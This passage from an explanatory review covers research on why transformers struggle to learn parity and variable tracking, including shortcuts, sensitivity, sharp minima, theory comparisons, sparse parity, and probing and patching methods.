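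Two layers were enough for parity at a length of 100, so the network could not have been updating a state once per layer. Training was unreliable. With 13 layers, many more than parity needs, the median run was still wrong about one time in ten. These figures are averages over all 100 positions, including the easy early ones, so accuracy on the last state alone could be lower.

The number of layers needed in training does not closely match the theory. The task with four items has a solution whose depth does not depend on length, and the task with five items probably does not, yet both took 13 layers to pass 99%. Liu and colleagues did not try to determine which solution each network had found, or whether the required depth grows slowly with length or stays fixed. According to *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), it is still an open question when training favors the algebraic solutions over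 combining updates one at a time or in pairs.

Liu and colleagues also gave their networks the correct state at every position during training, whereas Anil and colleagues' models learned from the final answer alone. When Liu and colleagues hid most of these states, transformers still learned parity but did much worse at tracking the order of five items. The LSTM learned both tasks perfectly.

Other kinds of help can lead a network to learn the pairing method specifically. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a four-layer transformer that learned the parity of 16 positions among 30. Its training examples at first included the intermediate results, which the experimenters removed in four stages. The final network was right on 100% of the validation examples using the input bits alone. Each layer combined results in pairs, and combining 16 bits this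 way takes exactly four rounds.

If layers serve as rounds of computation, a deeper network should stay accurate on longer inputs. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) observed this in small transformers that had to multiply sequences of up to 128 elements of a finite group, a family of tasks that includes parity. When the networks wrote no intermediate steps, their accuracy was high on short inputs and collapsed on longer ones, and the collapse came at greater lengths in networks with more layers. The networks correctly tracked an initial part of the sequence, whose length depended on their depth.

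### Exact shortcuts and accidental ones

Liu and colleagues call any solution a "shortcut" if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input. A shortcut in this sense can still be exact. Combining updates in pairs gives the right answer on every input the network has enough layers for. If each layer performs one round, 12 layers are enough for 2¹² = 4,096 updates, so tests on strings up to that length would produce no wrong answers that reveal the method. Counting ones also gives the right answer for every count that the network can correctly convert to odd or even.

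Other shortcuts depend on accidental patterns in the data, such as predicting False when a program's last operator is "and". Such a rule will be wrong on some programs even within the training range, and it could do worse than guessing on programs from a different generator.

More varied training data can remove a misleading regularity, but it can't let a 12-layer network perform a thirteenth round of computation. Adding layers would let the pairing method handle longer inputs, but any fixed number of layers still limits the length. If a network counts ones, training it on strings with more ones would extend the range of counts it answers reliably, but it still wouldn't learn what to answer beyond that range.

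A network that has only partly learned an exact method can also depend on accidents of its training data. Counting the ones solves parity for all 41 possible counts in a 40-bit string, but the trained network is reliable only for counts that were common in training, so its accuracy depends on how often the generator produced ones. Liu and colleagues describe this as a link between computational and statistical shortcuts. Even when the test distribution matches the training distribution, the network can fail on the rare string with very few ones.

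### Jumping to the end of a chain

In LEGO, the task with chains such as b = −a and c = +b, an exact shortcut can interfere with learning a more general procedure. Zhang and colleagues trained two transformers, BERT and ALBERT, to give the values of all the variables in a chain at once. Both have 12 layers, and unlike most language models, they let each position draw on later positions as well as earlier ones. BERT has separate weights for each layer, while ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer.

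When training covered all 12 variables, both networks learned the last variable before almost all the others. If they had been following the chain from the start, they should have learned it last. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the networks skipped the chain and counted minus signs.

Counting minus signs gives the right answer for a single chain of any length, but it fails when the form of the input changes. In "a = +1; b = −a; c = −a", both b and c equal −1, but the program has two minus signs, so the shortcut gives +1. Repeating a clause or adding a separate second chain causes the same failure.

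The shortcut also seemed to interfere with training. As accuracy on the last variable rose, accuracy fell on an early variable that the network had already learned. Accuracy on the last variable later fell too, then rose again along with accuracy on the other variables. This suggests that the networks stopped using the shortcut once they began to learn a procedure that worked for the whole chain.

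To measure the effect on longer chains, Zhang and colleagues trained some networks on the values of the first five variables and others on the first five plus the last. The networks also trained on the last variable did worse on the variables right after the fifth, even though they had received strictly more information. Part of their training had rewarded counting minus signs, which does not give the values of the variables in between.

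Without that shortcut, the architecture made a difference. When training covered only the first six variables, BERT did slightly better than chance on the seventh, while ALBERT was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth and above chance on the ninth. ALBERT reuses the same weights across its layers, which suits a procedure that repeats one step. Its advantage didn't come merely from having fewer weights, since a version of BERT reduced to about the same number failed even on some variables within the training range.

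Still, handling two or three extra variables is far from learning a procedure that works at any length. On a harder version of LEGO with six possible values, where networks cannot rely on counting minus signs, no network handled more than one extra variable.

Prior training on ordinary text helped a great deal in LEGO but made little difference in Anil and colleagues' experiments. A BERT model with this training handled much longer chains and did not learn the last variable early. Replacing "=" and "−" with arbitrary symbols changed nothing, so the benefit did not come from knowing what those symbols mean.

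Zhang and colleagues traced much of the improvement to two attention patterns, one linking identical tokens and one linking neighboring tokens. They obtained most of the same improvement when they set up these patterns in a BERT with otherwise random weights, using only random sequences. LEGO requires a network to connect two appearances of the same letter, but a plain string of bits does not, which may be why the earlier experiments showed no such benefit.

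Pretrained BERT did best when the chains had 20 variables and training covered the first 14, and it then generalized well to the last six. A 12-layer network that resolved one variable per layer could not get that far, so Zhang and colleagues suspected that BERT used a more compact method than following the chain link by link, such as combining several links in one layer.

### Shortcuts and learning a second task

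A general procedure should also be useful when the symbols change. Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, tested this by training BERT and ALBERT on three versions of LEGO in succession. Each version used a different pair of triangle symmetries, such as rotations or reflections, as its values, and each clause either kept the current value or switched it to the other. Every version was therefore the same parity problem with different names, so a network that had learned to alternate between two values needed to learn only the new labels.

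The training chains had four variables and the test chains had six. On the first version, BERT reached 100% on the fourth variable but stayed near chance on the fifth and sixth. ALBERT did much better on the longer chains and learned the later versions faster than the first. BERT benefited less from its earlier training, and in one of four runs it never learned even the fourth variable of the later versions.

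Redman and colleagues also examined smaller networks with six layers and one attention pattern per layer. In ALBERT, each clause mainly drew on the clause before it in the chain, as a step-by-step procedure would require. In BERT's later layers, every clause attended to a single token in the first clause. The researchers interpret BERT's pattern as a sign of a shortcut, but acknowledge that proving ALBERT runs a loop would require intervening on the network.

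Both networks also forgot what they had learned, which shortcuts do not explain. After training on a new version, their accuracy on the old ones fell to nearly 0%, even though ALBERT had found a more general solution. Mixing in 1% of the old examples almost completely solved this problem for both.

A harder test required the networks to combine what they had learned from versions of the task that shared one symmetry. The small ALBERT was right about 35% of the time on the fifth variable of mixed chains, and nearly 60% when its training included some earlier examples. It reached 85% when trained on mixed chains from the start. Gradually combining the versions during training brought ALBERT to about that level, but not BERT. Redman and colleagues conclude that BERT's first shortcut had become entrenched. The result shows that an early shortcut can limit later learning, but not how often it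 does so in practice, because the chains were very short and the networks were much smaller than current language models.

### Low loss and high confidence

When the same data allow several solutions, the training loss does not show whether a network has found the right one. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, runs with equal loss differed in how well they generalized, and only tests at other lengths could reveal the difference. The largest learning rates that kept training stable generalized best.

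*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) examines a related measure, perplexity, which depends on the probability a model gives to the correct answer. Perplexity is 1 for a model that is always certain and right, and 2 for one that always gives odd and even equal probability. Its logarithm is the loss that training usually minimizes.

Suppose a model gives its preferred answer probability c every time and is right in a fraction a of cases. Its log-perplexity is then

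L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c).

A model that guesses with c = 0.5 has L = 0.69. A model that is right 60% of the time with c = 0.9 is more accurate but has a higher L, 0.98. At that confidence, it would need 73% accuracy to match the guesser's L. Choosing the model with the lower perplexity can therefore mean choosing the less accurate one.

Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer for 5,000 steps on parity for strings of up to 16 bits. They saved a copy every 100 steps and tested each one on new strings from the training range and on strings of 128 bits. Within the training range, lower perplexity was strongly correlated with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). At 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so copies with worse perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate copy at that length had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident.

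A network can also be highly confident without having learned the right solution. For example, a network that counts ones can be just as confident about a count for which it has no threshold as about a familiar count. The copy that was most accurate at 128 bits was not necessarily closer to the intended algorithm than the others. The other experiments suggest that all the copies would be close to 50% accuracy at that length, which is eight times the training length. If so, the differences between them would be small and could be partly due to chance.

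## Why parity is hard to learn

A network can fail at parity because no setting of its weights computes it (a limit on *expressivity*) or because such a setting exists but training doesn't find it (a limit on *learnability*). Theorists have shown that suitable weights exist for transformers that answer in one forward pass, so learnability must explain most of their difficulty with parity.

### What a transformer can represent

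In 2020, Michael Hahn proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that two simplified kinds of transformer cannot compute parity for all input lengths. In one, each attention pattern picks out a single position. In the other, attention averages over positions, as it does in practice, but the network lacks layer normalization, a rescaling step that real transformers have.

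In the second case, the obstacle is how little one bit changes attention's output. If attention averages 1,000 bits, of which 500 are ones, the result is 0.500. Changing a zero to a one raises it to 0.501, and the answer must switch from even to odd. The rest of the network therefore has to turn a difference of 0.001 into a difference of 1. With 10,000 bits, the difference is only 0.0001. One bit shifts an average over n positions by 1/n. A network with fixed weights can magnify a difference only so much, so beyond some length the shift is too small for it to produce the right answer.

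Layer normalization offers a way around this limit. It takes the list of numbers at a position and replaces each number y with

(y − mean) / √(σ² + ε),

where σ² is the variance of the list and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is zero, the list (0.001, −0.001) becomes (1, −1), and so does (0.0001, −0.0001), so the size of the difference no longer matters. If ε is 0.00001, the two lists become roughly (0.3, −0.3) and (0.03, −0.03), and a small enough signal stays small.

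In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), David Chiang and Peter Cholak used this step to build a two-layer transformer, with weights set by hand, that computes parity for inputs of every length. They tried to train a network to the same solution but failed, and they noticed that a small change to one particular number in their construction raised the loss sharply.

Their network also needs the length of the string, n, in advance, because it labels position i with the fraction i/n. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) removed this and other unrealistic features, but needed two more layers. Their four-layer network uses ordinary attention, needs no layer normalization and works whether or not positions can attend to later ones. Hahn's limit does not rule it out, because its position labels can grow with the position and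 its answer counts as correct whenever the right token has the highest probability, however small the margin.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proved that two layers are the minimum for a single network that must handle strings of every length. The one-layer solution of Liu and colleagues is consistent with this because its table of sums has to grow with the string.

### Sensitivity

If the weights exist, something about parity must make them hard to reach. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to how many single-bit changes to a string would change the answer. They write bits and answers as +1 and −1 and define the *sensitivity* of a function f at a string x as

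s(x, f) = ¼ Σᵢ (f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped))².

If a flip changes the answer, the difference is 2 and its square is 4, so the factor ¼ makes each such flip count as one. The *average sensitivity* is the mean of s(x, f) over all 2ⁿ strings of length n.

The majority function returns the more common bit in a string. For three-bit strings, flipping a single bit of 111 or 000 never changes the answer. For each of the other six strings, such as 110, two of the three possible flips change it. The average sensitivity, which is the mean number of flips that change the answer, is therefore (6 × 2)/8 = 1.5. Flipping any bit of any string changes its parity, so parity has an average sensitivity of 3, the maximum for three-bit strings.

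| Function | Average sensitivity, 3 bits | Average sensitivity, 101 bits | Growth with length n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 3 | 101 | n |
| Majority | 1.5 | 8.0 | √n |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | constant |
| Mean of the bits | 0.33 | 0.01 | 1/n |

Sensitivity can also be measured for programs. In a LEGO chain, changing any one sign changes the last value, so the sensitivity to signs equals the number of links. Lines that erase earlier values lower this sensitivity.

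Sensitivity explains why a one-layer transformer can't compute parity. Kozachinskiy and colleagues showed that the average sensitivity of such a transformer can grow only about as fast as √n, up to logarithmic factors. The average sensitivity of majority grows at about that rate, and one layer can compute majority by comparing the average bit with one half. The average sensitivity of parity grows much faster. This argument no longer applies with more layers, where the difficulty comes from the location of the right weights in weight space rather than from what the network can compute.

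### Sharp minima

The training loss is like the height of a landscape with a horizontal direction for each weight. Training moves downhill toward a low point, called a minimum. A minimum is *sharp* if small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot, and *flat* if they raise it only a little.

Hahn and Rofin first showed that, to compute parity, a transformer needs larger weights, stronger magnification by layer normalization, or both, as strings get longer. They then asked what happens when someone adds a small random change Δ to all the weights θ. Their measure of sharpness is

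L = average of (T(x; θ + Δ) − T(x; θ))²,

where T(x; θ) is the network's output on string x, and the average covers all strings and all changes Δ of a given size. For a network that outputs exactly +1 or −1, they proved that

L ≥ (average sensitivity)/n − (a term that shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider).

The inequality holds in the limit of long strings, for arbitrarily small changes, if the network's width is more than 12 times its number of layers. Most real transformers easily meet this condition.

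For parity, the first term is n/n = 1, which is the squared error of a network that ignores its input and always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers. So any change to the weights, however small, ruins the solution on long enough strings. For majority, the first term is about 0.08 at 101 bits and tends to zero as strings get longer. For the first bit, it is 1/n. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that solutions for these two functions are similarly fragile.

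The proof relies on the fact that layer normalization magnifies strongly only if the numbers in a list are almost equal. A random change to the weights makes these numbers less equal, which reduces the magnification and makes the network less sensitive to its input.

Length generalization can fail for reasons other than shortcuts. Training never reaches a minimum exactly. Even if it came very close to weights that compute parity at every length, the small remaining error would cause mistakes on long enough strings.

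Hahn and Rofin tested the theory by training transformers on parity, majority, first bit and mean, at lengths from 4 to 30. They trained each network on strings of a single length and repeated the training ten times for every function and length. The sharpness of the parity solutions rose steadily with length. For the other three functions, it was lower by orders of magnitude and rose little. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero, and later declined but did not disappear.

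They discarded runs that did not reach a low error, so the measurements describe the solutions that training found, not how often it found one. Still, training can fit parity on strings of 25 bits, so it can reach the sharp minima at such lengths.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced parity with random functions of ten bits, trained a network on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and had it label the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, especially when the training set was small, and networks that fitted the completed functions had flatter minima. So when several functions fit the training data, transformers tend to learn less sensitive ones, whereas parity is as sensitive as a function can be.

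Writing out the running parity at each step removes the problem, because each new value depends on only two inputs, the previous parity and the next bit, however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin proved more generally that each scratchpad step has bounded sensitivity for any task with a finite set of states. In their experiment, the sharpness stayed low even at lengths around 300.

The paper lists four limits of its results. The theorems concern very long strings and don't give tight bounds for any particular length. They cover only functions with a single output, and only transformers in which every position can attend to every other, whereas most language models let a position attend only to earlier ones. They also describe the loss landscape but not how training moves through it. This last limit matters most here, because a sharp minimum is harder to find only if training tends to settle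 in flat ones. There is evidence that it does, but no proof for transformers learning parity.

### Starting points and the amount of data

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, which studies the random weights from which training begins. They looked at how sensitivity varies from string to string, rather than at its average. They proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function that has low sensitivity at many strings. Parity has no such strings, because its sensitivity is n at every string. The weights that compute parity on long inputs therefore have zero volume among all possible weights, much as a line has zero area in a plane.

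This obstacle is weaker than it may seem. The theorem also rules out the first-bit function, which has no insensitive string because flipping the first bit always changes the answer, yet transformers learn that function well at ordinary lengths. Training also moves the weights away from their starting point, and weights near a set of zero volume can still compute the function correctly for all strings of practical length. Still, Kövér and colleagues found that the preference for low sensitivity persists after training, and that transformers reliably learn majority, which has an enormous number of insensitive strings.

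Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, asked how well a transformer that fits its training data should do on new data from the same distribution. Their starting point is that any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities of subsets. With bits written as ±1, the majority of three bits is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

The function's *spectral sparsity* is the number of terms in this sum, which is four. Its *degree* is the number of bits in the longest term, which is three. We can also get the average sensitivity from the sum by squaring each coefficient, multiplying each square by the number of bits in its term, and adding the results. This gives 3 × ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5, as before.

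The part of the bound that depends on sharpness grows with the sparsity times the cube of the degree. Full parity has a single term, but its degree is the input length, n. For one forward pass, the bound on the error grows exponentially with n. If the model writes out intermediate steps, each step has degree 2 and the bound grows only linearly.

These are upper bounds, so a large value does not prove that the error is large. They also assume an idealized learner that finds a solution at least as flat, and with weights at least as small, as one the researchers built by hand. That assumption held in their experiments, where the trained networks were about a hundred times flatter than the hand-built ones. The gap between training and test error also grew faster than linearly with the degree, as the bound suggests. But the experiments stopped at degree 5, the highest at which training still converged,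 so they did not come close to testing full parity.

### Predicting length generalization from programs

Other researchers have studied which procedures suit a transformer. In 2021, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. A RASP program can process all positions at once or gather information across positions, as attention does, but it cannot contain a loop. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues restricted RASP to operations they considered learnable and called the result RASP-L. Its variables hold only small whole numbers, and a program can compare positions or step to the next one but cannot do other arithmetic on positions.

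They conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at all lengths, the solution is a short RASP-L program, and the training data are varied enough to rule out shortcuts. A shortcut here is a shorter program that fits the training data but fails on other inputs.

Parity fails the second condition. Keeping a running parity requires a loop, which RASP-L lacks. Counting the ones doesn't help, because no simple operation can determine whether a sum of any size is odd.

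Zhou and colleagues tested the conjecture on seven tasks. Four had short programs, including counting from one number to another. Networks trained to count through sequences of up to 50 numbers did so almost perfectly for sequences of 100. Parity was one of the three tasks without a short program, and accuracy fell to chance on strings five or more tokens longer than those in training. They present the conjecture as a way to predict results and do not argue that trained networks contain the corresponding programs. A practical weakness of the conjecture is that a task may have a short program that nobody has found.

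C-RASP, a related language, removes this weakness because it is defined exactly enough to prove that it cannot express a given task. Its main operation counts how many positions so far meet a condition. A program can add these counts, multiply them by constants and compare the results. Checking whether a string has more ones than zeros takes a single comparison. Parity would need a separate comparison for every odd number of ones (1, 3, 5 and so on), and no finite program can hold them all.

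Parity with a capped number of ones seemed to contradict the hypothesis that C-RASP marks the boundary of length generalization. The cap leaves finitely many even counts to check, so C-RASP can express the task, yet transformers still generalize poorly. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, resolved this by considering program size. They proved that, for two restricted forms of C-RASP, the number of training examples that guarantees generalization is at most exponential in the size of the program. Checking for more than k ones takes a program whose size grows with the number of digits in k, so the bound grows only as a power of k. Checking that the number of ones is even and at most 2k takes a program whose size is proportional to k, so the bound is exponential in k.

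To test this, they trained four-layer transformers for k between 2 and 64 and tested them on strings up to three times as long as the training strings. On the longest strings, accuracy was at least 93.8% for "more than k ones" and at least 96.8% for "more than k ones, and more ones than zeros". Accuracy on capped parity was nearly perfect at k = 2 but fell to 93.1% at k = 4, 84.2% at k = 8 and 74.2% at k = 64.

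The last figure need not reflect any ability to tell odd from even, although it looks well above chance. By design, half the strings met both conditions, a quarter had an odd number of ones, and a quarter had an even number above the cap. A rule that ignores parity and accepts every string within the cap is right on the first half and the last quarter, or 75% of the strings. Capped parity is also easier than full parity, for which earlier experiments had found no reliable generalization.

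### Seven theories on the same tasks

Each of these accounts correctly classifies parity as hard, but that alone is weak support for any of them. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories on 19 tasks, including majority, parity, addition, looking up an item in a list and finding paths in a network. They worked out whether each task is easy or hard under each theory, writing new proofs where none existed. They then trained small transformers to see which tasks were hard.

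| Theory | How it models a transformer | Parity | Correct in-distribution | Correct on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free languages | Each attention pattern selects one earlier position | Hard | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 |
| AC⁰ | A circuit of fixed depth with "and", "or" and "not" | Hard | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus units that compare a sum with a threshold | Easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
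| C-RASP | A program that counts earlier positions | Hard | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 |
| MPC | Machines that exchange messages in a few rounds | Easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| BAPO | A limited amount of information passes from the first part of the input to the rest | Easy | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | Sensitive functions have sharp minima | Hard | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |

The in-distribution tests used a four-layer transformer, inputs of size 8 to 256 and training sets of 256 to 65,536 examples. The researchers used a generous criterion, counting a task as solved at a given size if one run out of five reached 90% with any size of training set, on a scale where guessing scores 0%. For the tests on longer inputs, they trained on sizes 8 to 32, tested on sizes up to 256 and tried 27 combinations of network size and position encoding.

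No theory matched all the results. C-RASP came closest, but it classifies a simple task as hard. In that task, the network finds the previous occurrence of a symbol and reports what followed it. Five of the 27 combinations learned the task and generalized to the longest inputs. C-RASP fails here because its counting operation cannot select positions based on the content of the text. Theories in which attention selects single positions have the opposite problem. They classify majority as hard, but transformers learned it and generalized well. The sensitivity theory applies to only nine of the tasks, and three of those were harder than it implies.

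Classifying a task as "hard" was right more often than classifying it as "easy". The "easy" classifications often rely on hand-built networks that training may never find. For example, TC⁰, MPC and BAPO all classify parity as easy, but the transformers failed at it even at the smallest size.

### When training does not even fit the data

When Altabaa and colleagues trained networks on the parity of eight-bit strings, using their largest training set, the networks got only 49.7% to 59.1% of their own training examples right. There are 256 eight-bit strings, so the 65,536 examples contained an average of 256 copies of each. Memorizing 256 answers would have been enough to get every example right, and Kozachinskiy's construction shows that four layers are enough to compute parity for strings of every length. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main barrier was optimization, or finding good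 weights, and suspect that the sensitivity theory comes closest to the real mechanism.

Three of the other theories also correctly classify parity as hard, but their reason, that no suitable weights exist, is probably wrong. The sensitivity theory does not fully explain the difficulty either, because its theorems describe very long strings and give no reason to expect trouble at eight bits.

The 30-bit networks of Anil and colleagues failed on longer strings but were right within the training range, so they had learned a shortcut. A network that scores 55% on its own training set has learned neither the intended algorithm nor a substitute for it, so its errors on longer strings don't show which procedure transformers tend to learn. Training accuracy is therefore the first figure to check in any report that transformers fail at parity.

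Whether training fits parity also depends heavily on the set-up. Anil and colleagues trained transformers that fit much longer strings, as did Liu and colleagues. The easy early positions, for which training also supplied the answers, may have helped the networks of Liu and colleagues start learning. Altabaa and colleagues saw a similar effect on another task. When trained on final answers alone, their networks failed to learn whether a graph contains a given edge, but they could learn it when the training data gave an answer for every edge. The failure at eight bits occurred with one architecture and training budget, and a different set-up might well avoid it.

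A loss landscape can be hard to descend even if it has no false minima, which are points that are not optimal but have no downhill path. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves this for tree tensor networks, which combine inputs in pairs, level by level, and can compute parity by taking the XOR of each pair. From one half-trained state, every downhill path has order at least n/2, where n is the length of the string. For long strings, a small step along such a path hardly lowers the loss, so gradient-based methods get almost no signal. The proof does not cover transformers, which have a different structure.

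### Sparse parity and the problem of search

Sparse parity, in which only k of the n bits affect the result, is hard because the learner has to search for the right positions. The sharpness theorem is not an obstacle here, because with k = 3 the average sensitivity is 3 at any length.

Suppose the answer is the parity of three bits out of 50. There are (50 × 49 × 48)/6 = 19,600 possible subsets of three bits. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong subsets, since the parity of a wrong subset matches the answer half the time. After 20 examples, the expected number of wrong subsets that still fit is 19,599/2²⁰, or about 0.02. Twenty examples therefore almost always contain enough information to identify the right subset.

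Using that information is harder. By the pairing argument for full parity, a rule that includes just two of the three positions is still right only half the time. Accuracy therefore doesn't show when a guess is close, and a learner that relies on it has to try subsets one after another. If all the answers are correct, the positions can be found quickly by treating each example as an equation and solving the equations together, but training by small weight adjustments doesn't work that way. Solving the equations this way also fails if some answers are wrong, and several cryptographic schemes rely on the assumption that the noisy problem has no fast solution.

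Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on sparse parity, with n = 10 to 30 bits, of which k = 2 to 4 determined the answer. With a suitable learning rate, nearly all of them learned it within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. Transformers also learned it, but they needed larger batches of examples and were less reliable. The number of steps needed grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, which is close to the best that theory allows for methods that learn only from averages over noisy examples.

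Accuracy stayed at chance for most of training and then suddenly rose to 100%. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think that the network was not trying weights at random until it found ones that worked. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs did. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network received. Making the network wider should speed up a random search in proportion, but it stopped helping beyond a certain size.

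Their alternative is that the network makes steady progress that loss and accuracy do not reflect. The simplest case has a single unit. Let the bits be +1 or −1, so that the answer is the product of the bits that count, and let all the unit's weights start at 1, so that the unit is active when +1s are in the majority. The first training step changes the weight at each position in proportion to the average of

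answer × bit at that position × (1 if the unit is active, otherwise 0).

Suppose only bits 4 and 9 count. At position 4, the answer times the bit is bit 4 × bit 9 × bit 4, which equals bit 9. When the unit is active, most bits are +1, so bit 9 is +1 slightly more often than not and the average is positive. At position 20, the product involves three different bits, and its average is much closer to zero. With 51 bits, the average is about 0.056 at position 4 and −0.001 at position 20. The two positions that count therefore receive an adjustment about 49 times as large as the rest, although the unit's answers are still no better than guesses.

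This difference shrinks quickly as more bits count. It is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), so estimating it takes roughly n^(k−1) examples, or about 130,000 when four of 51 bits count. Barak and colleagues proved that certain two-layer networks learn sparse parity this way, given large enough batches. For a more idealized network, they proved that almost all the training time passes before the error falls below 49%. In their experiments, the distance of the weights from their starting values grew throughout the apparent standstill when there was a parity to find, and behaved differently when the answers were random.

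The standstill is thus a poor reason to conclude that a network cannot learn a task. Success on short strings is also a poor guide to success on longer ones. The transformers of Altabaa and colleagues met the generous criterion for sparse parity at every size, but with 64 or more bits at most one run in 25 succeeded. They never learned a variant in which the input lists the two or three positions to combine. This variant removes the search for a hidden subset, but the network has to look up bits at positions that change from one example to the next.

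Researchers continue to use sparse parity to study such delays. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reuses Barak and colleagues' transformer, on parity with three relevant bits out of 40, to study *grokking*, in which a network fits its training set long before it does well on new examples. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares transformers with simpler networks on noisy versions of the task. The bias that helps transformers learn from noisy data also makes them poor at learning some complex functions when a shortcut is available, and they then often fail to minimize the loss. One proposed explanation is that attention can find the relevant positions quickly only while the useful part of each weight update stands out from the noise, and it stands out less as the data become more varied. The experiments do not yet test this explanation.

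Extra information during training can make the search much smaller. There are about 145 million ways to choose 16 positions among 30, but the transformer in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* could find the relevant inputs two at a time because it was first trained with intermediate results, which provided feedback on each pair.

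## What is found inside trained networks

To find out which procedure a transformer has learned, researchers examine the lists of numbers its layers produce at each position in the text. Any record of the state must be in these lists.

### Probes and the presence of information

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a transformer given "a = True; b = not a; a = b" has computed that a is now False. The researcher runs the network on thousands of such programs and saves the list of numbers it produces at one place, such as the end of the third statement after layer 6. Executing each program gives the correct value of a for each list. The researcher then trains a probe, usually a weighted sum with a threshold, to predict the value from the list while the network's own weights stay fixed, and tests the probe on new programs. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the value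 becomes readable.

If the probe does much better than chance, the information is present at that place. But the right baseline is not always obvious. Tang and colleagues studied texts about objects in boxes and trained a separate probe for each of 100 possible objects. A box held at most three objects, so probes that always answered "not in this box" would have been right at least 97% of the time. The researchers therefore also reported accuracy for only the objects that the text mentioned.

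Low accuracy is harder to interpret. The information may be absent, or it may be spread over several positions or in a form that can't be recovered with a weighted sum. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 found many kinds of information in networks. They add that researchers still need to consider carefully what follows from its presence.

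### Activation patching and the use of information

To find out whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to change it and see what happens to the answer. Take two programs that differ in one digit:

a = 3; b = a; print(b)

a = 7; b = a; print(b)

The researcher runs the network on the first program and saves all its internal activity. While running the network on the second program, the researcher overwrites the list at one position and layer with the saved list from the first run, then lets the remaining layers continue as usual. If the answer changes from 7 to 3, the overwritten place was carrying the digit to the output. If overwriting the list at the second "a" changes the answer after layer 7 but not after layer 5, the digit reached that position between those layers.

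Many patches only shift the probabilities, so researchers often use a graded score. Let D be the log-probability of the first program's answer minus that of the second program's answer. The score is

(D with the patch − D in the second run) / (D in the first run − D in the second run).

If D is 6 in the first run, −6 in the second and 3 with the patch, the score is 9/12, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the first answer, and 0 means it had no effect.

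An experiment by Tang and colleagues shows that a network can contain information it does not use. When a text contained an instruction such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could read from CodeLlama-13B's activity that the jar was gone, both at the word "jar" and at the number 2. The researchers then erased this information at each place separately. Erasing it at "jar" in the early layers made the model treat the jar as still in the box, but erasing it at the box number did not. The model was using the removal information attached to the object, not the equally readable information about which box the object had left.

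It follows that "Remove the hat from Box 0" should make the model treat a hat in Box 3 as removed, even though Box 0 never held one. In 300 texts of this kind, CodeLlama-13B made this error 84% of the time, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B made it 49% of the time.

Patching shows that a location in the network matters for the pairs of inputs tested, but not how the network computed the information held there. It can also miss backup components that would take over if others failed. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), which traces how language models handle a single swap between boxes, acknowledges that the components it identified may not include such backups.

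### A transformer learns to follow references

Wu and colleagues used patching to study how a network learns variable assignment during training. In each 17-line program, the network must find a digit that lies one to four references away, among distractor chains. They trained a transformer from random weights on 450,000 programs and held back 49,000 for testing. The network has 12 layers and 37.8 million weights. Each layer has eight attention *heads*, which are separate attention patterns that can each move different information.

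Accuracy rose in two jumps, with a long plateau between them.

| Phase | Training steps | Test accuracy | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing digits | 0 to 800 | About 12% | Answers with a digit, but has no method for choosing it |
| Guessing from early lines | 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Favors the digit on line 1 or line 2 |
| Following references | 34,000 to 105,400 | Rises to over 99.9% | Finds the answer wherever it is |

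During the plateau, the network correctly answered over 90% of programs with the answer on line 1 and about 65% of those with the answer on line 2. It did better on long chains than on short ones because the generator tends to start long chains near the top of the program. A network that followed references would show the opposite pattern. Accuracy improved most slowly on programs with a single reference, since their answer could be on any line.

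Five more runs with different random starting points went through the same three phases. Wu and colleagues also removed 10% of the variable-digit pairings from the training data. The network learned just as well and handled the missing pairings, so it hadn't simply memorized the ones it was trained on.

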